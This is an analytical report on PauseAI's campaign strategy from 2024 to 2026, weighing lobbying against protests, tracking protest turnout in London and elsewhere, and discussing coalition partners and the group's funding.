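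Politicians and their staff were willing to listen in these cases, which gives some support to Meindertsma's view of lobbying, although a promise to send an email is far from a change in policy. The cases do not support his claim that protests help campaigners get meetings, since Kyriacos credited the meeting with the minister to a single email. Kyriacos did mention PauseAI in his standard letter, but alongside other groups and his own work.

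Later evidence also favours lobbying, though it comes from people involved in the movement. PauseAI's Australian chapter reported in December 2025 that volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting had prompted five politicians to sign a statement on superintelligence. That month it also celebrated the announcement of an Australian safety institute, which had been one of its three main policy goals. Lobbying may have helped, but Australia had endorsed the growth of such institutes at Seoul, and other groups wanted one too. According to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a later PauseAI gathering, the protest there was good for solidarity but attracted limited outside attention.

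If Meindertsma was right, PauseAI had set the May protests a goal better suited to lobbying. Persuading a minister to change travel plans or propose a treaty takes meetings with the minister's staff, preferably months ahead. Protests are better at attracting recruits and making a group known, but PauseAI has published no figures for how many people joined after 13 May or how many politicians then agreed to meet its volunteers.

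## How PauseAI's approach changed after Seoul, 2025 to 2026

PauseAI expected little from the Paris summit but still organised protests in about 18 cities. Valentine Jones reported in a local newspaper article, *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, that around 20 members met in Parliament Square in London on Sunday 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened. The turnout was no larger than Gordon had found outside the technology department nine months earlier.

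Joseph Miller, who co-hosted the protest and now directs PauseAI UK, has since said that he was busy at the time and did far less organising than usual. He was also running the British chapter largely alone. The flat turnout may therefore reflect his limited time more than the level of interest in summits. The Paris meeting opened no treaty talks, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its non-binding declaration.

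### Emails for the Delhi summit

For the Delhi summit of February 2026, PauseAI asked its supporters to write to politicians and sign a petition. PauseAI reported that twelve national chapters took part, and that the campaign produced thousands of signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. It mentioned no street protests. A protest in Delhi would have been difficult because the group had no organised presence in Asia.

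The campaign reached about as many countries as the protests of 13 May 2024, but taking part required much less effort. PauseAI's new emailing tool, Activoice, lets someone send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. A politician may discount a message that took so little effort, though it at least comes from a constituent and reaches the right office. PauseAI has not said how many politicians replied, or whether any of them raised the idea of a pause in Delhi.

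Activoice also gave PauseAI its first real participation figures. The group admitted that it previously had no way to track participation, which may help explain why it never published a total for May 2024.

PauseAI still put some effort into summits. In 2026, its French chapter ran a campaign around the G7 summit and packaged the materials for other chapters to reuse.

### Protests at company offices

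In June 2025 PauseAI brought about 60 volunteers to London for its first training conference, and they protested outside Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Two months later about 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI UK to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. TIME's report on the letter established that Google had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

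A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI pointed out that this followed the letter, but Google may have planned it anyway. Still, the Seoul commitments had proved more useful to PauseAI than its dismissal of them in 2024 suggested, because they gave protesters a published promise to cite against a named company.

A much larger protest followed on 28 February 2026, when marchers went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google. PauseAI organised it with several smaller organisations and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with AI's present harms. On the event page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, PauseAI UK asked the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", which it defined as a willingness to pause if every other developer did so at the same time and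 independent auditors checked that companies and countries were complying.

This was one of the three requests from May 2024, so PauseAI had changed its audience more than its demand. In its press release, PauseAI said that Hassabis had already agreed to support a pause in principle, and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

PauseAI put the march at more than 300 people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an unattributed estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. These numbers are compatible, since people came and went. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), an account by a volunteer who took part, gives "thousands", which is incompatible with every other count.

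Even 300 was about fifteen times the turnout in London in May 2024, but the increase should not be credited to the switch from targeting ministers to targeting companies. By then PauseAI had been recruiting for nearly two more years and had more organisers, and its partners brought their own supporters. PauseAI UK thought the two main groups had contributed equally, while one marcher guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one.

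Training conferences also complicate the comparison. Transformer put the previous summer's protest at "just a few dozen people", so volunteers already in London for the conference could have made up most of the crowd. About 80 people attended a second conference in Brussels in the same month as the 2026 march, but it is unclear how many of them went on to London.

### A constituency politicians can count

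In May 2024 PauseAI hoped to convince a few ministers that only they could solve the problem. In a fundraising post for the group in mid-2026, Maxime Fournes, who succeeded Meindertsma as chief executive, and Matilda da Rui, the deputy director of PauseAI UK, argued that a politician can be convinced and still do nothing.

They imagine an expert briefing a Member of the European Parliament on the dangers of AI. She believes most of it, but acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about AI, so she does nothing. If she had heard from worried constituents for six months beforehand, she would have had the political support to act on the same briefing.

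Da Rui and Fournes see protests as a way to show politicians how many people care and how seriously. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They expect volunteers' emails to work the same way, and think the writing can be clumsy because experts will make the argument and the emails only have to show that voters care.

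Summits come much later in this plan than they did in 2024. Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs visible public support, agreement among experts and other elites, willing governments in several major powers, a treaty framework ready to use, and a movement able to exploit a sudden crisis. They still want a government to convene negotiations, as Britain did at Bletchley Park, but they think this will work only once domestic politics has shifted in enough other countries. This order is more realistic than PauseAI's approach before Seoul, when it asked ministers to start negotiating a treaty that few of their voters had raised with them.

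Their main evidence is a remark by Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026. She agreed with the group but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and the people quoting her were raising money to build public support. Asking for more support can also be a polite way to decline. Another politician at the conference apparently didn't need a mass movement behind him to suggest restrictions. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards restrictions on developing models above certain capability thresholds.

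In the comments on the post, a French AI safety researcher pointed out that the US government had recently banned Anthropic's Fable model, although no visible public campaign had asked it to. Fournes conceded that it was too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency. He argued more narrowly that a lasting international pause would conflict with both a powerful industry's interests and governments' own ambitions, and that another leader can reverse a sudden decision just as quickly as it was made. This is plausible but hard to test, because no government has yet tried to agree such a pause. Da Rui and Fournes themselves note that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, did not need a strong constituency.

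Another commenter liked the strategy but had not donated, because the most advanced models come from the United States and China and PauseAI works in neither (PauseAI US is a separate organization). Two Australian volunteers replied that middle powers have influence with both countries and can propose terms that neither would see as surrender. The commenter accepted that this influence exists but guessed that a treaty started by American policymakers would be three times as likely to go through as one started by Australian policymakers, and admitted having no evidence for the number. A constituency in Britain or France can only put indirect pressure on the American and Chinese governments, which matter most.

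### Whether turnout doubles every seven months

In spring 2026 Miller said that attendance at PauseAI's British protests had doubled roughly every seven months. He later told Foot (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026) that only he and one other person had come to the first British protest in 2023.

The largest protest so far took place on 21 November 2026, when PauseAI supporters marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at around 1,000 but did not say who had counted. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only "hundreds".

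| Date | Place in London | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (first British protest) | Google DeepMind | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| 13 May 2024 | Technology department | About 20 | Gordon |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square | About 20 | Valentine Jones |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google | About 300 at peak | Transformer |
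| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | Around 1,000, or "hundreds" | Mills; Anadolu Agency |

If turnout had doubled every seven months from 20 in May 2024, it would have reached nearly 50 by February 2025 and about 170 by February 2026. Actual turnout was about 20 and then about 300, so it stalled before overtaking the trend. Counting only half of the 2026 marchers as PauseAI's gives about 150, close to the projected 170, but that share is PauseAI UK's own estimate.

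The November march is a better test because Miller made the claim before it happened. At his rate, 300 in February would become about 700 by November. Both reports are loose enough that either could be consistent with that. Miller has said that nobody should treat seven months as a precise number, and that his point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. The counts support that more modest claim, at least for London.

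They do not show that PauseAI's tactics caused the growth. PauseAI UK expects most of its recruits to join because of progress in AI, and the events of September 2026 fit that expectation well. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) attributes the warning to a researcher at Anthropic. Miller said that everything had "completely changed" in a week, though PauseAI's message had stayed the same.

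Tens of thousands of new supporters signed up, but about 1,000 at most came to the march two months later. Although many of the supporters may live far from London, a politician trying to judge how much voters care would have reason to look at the turnout.

The November march also weakens the case for targeting companies. It targeted the British government, as a smaller protest outside Downing Street had in September, and it seems to have drawn more people than the march past the technology companies' offices. The most likely explanation is that the news had made people more worried, regardless of where the march went.

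Protests also grew outside London. On 5 December 2026, several hundred people joined a PauseAI demonstration in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish press reports. In the United States, other groups held a nationwide protest in October, which KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered from outside OpenAI's headquarters.

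### Small protests and political allies

Small protests can have large effects. Campaigners against genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s relied on stunts, such as dressing as superheroes to take over the offices of the seed company Monsanto, and the press covered them widely. In Britain, opposition to the crops rose from 33 to 51 per cent between 1996 and 1999, and by then the EU had in effect stopped approving new modified crops.

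But those campaigners had advantages that PauseAI lacked in May 2024. Green parties held office in several countries, and the mad cow disease crisis had just made the public distrust official assurances about food. A government could also ban a crop on its own territory, whereas a pause needs an international agreement. On this comparison, PauseAI's shortage of political allies was a bigger problem than the size of its protests.

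PauseAI has since found some help from politicians. Several signed the letter to Hassabis, eight MEPs came to the Brussels conference, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Iqbal Mohamed, a British MP, tabled one of PauseAI UK's proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Most of this help falls well short of support for a pause. The letter, for example, asked a company to keep promises it had already made.

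On the day of the September protest, Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI and was ready to work with international partners. PauseAI would have welcomed both remarks, but the warnings she mentioned came from people building the technology, not from voters or campaigners.

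### What the coalition cost

Partner groups increased turnout at the February 2026 protest, but many of their supporters had other concerns. A reporter for Transformer met picture-book illustrators who were angry that AI companies had used their work, and heard frequent complaints about data centres and their use of water. One guest speaker, who had won a court case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. In its statement, the coalition asked the government for binding citizens' assemblies as well as a global pause (MLex, *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt*, 2026).

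One marcher who favoured such alliances complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction at all. PauseAI said that in the discussion that followed, people worried about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The same marcher disputed this, recalling that groups of about eight listed their concerns, someone combined the lists, and nobody changed their mind. Extinction appeared on the final list because people who already feared it had brought it up. Another participant remembered the discussion similarly, so PauseAI's version looks too favourable.

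Da Rui and Fournes are aware of the danger. They plan to keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, to license the PauseAI name to chapters on terms that let the central organisation withdraw it, and to rely on the name to keep the demand clear. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, but said that volunteers always bring conversations with politicians back to extinction. This may work in a meeting with two or three people, but it is much harder at a march where other groups choose some of the speakers.

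By the end of 2026 the two main partners were holding separate marches. On 5 December Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along almost the same route PauseAI had taken two weeks earlier. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people worried about surveillance, misinformation, copyright and data centres, and mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. At PauseAI's march, by contrast, a protester quoted in Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* feared that companies might reach superintelligence within a year or two. There is no sign of a quarrel, and each group could now draw a crowd alone. Marching separately makes each group's demands clearer but reduces its turnout.

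Recruiting people through other concerns has proved difficult as well. One organiser persuaded the administrators of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody seems to have responded. After about a year of such attempts, including campaigns on copyright, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should always put extinction first. The surge of September 2026 followed a warning about extinction, which gives that conclusion some support.

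PauseAI has not entirely accepted it. Its second international campaign of 2026 used fear of losing jobs to draw people into the subject. In France, this led to three simultaneous demonstrations, more than 70 personal testimonies and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. These figures show that people will take part in a campaign about jobs. PauseAI started with jobs to win support for a pause because of the risk of extinction, but it has not said how many participants went on to support one for that reason.

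### Funding after October 2026

In its mid-2026 post, PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. It is not known how much it raised. Its chapters were still organising large protests in November and December, but they rely mostly on their own resources and volunteers, so the protests are not evidence that the central team had found the money.

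On 25 November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field, and that new money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates founded such a group and is sympathetic to them, but the warning suggests that funding had not yet risen to match the autumn's surge in support.
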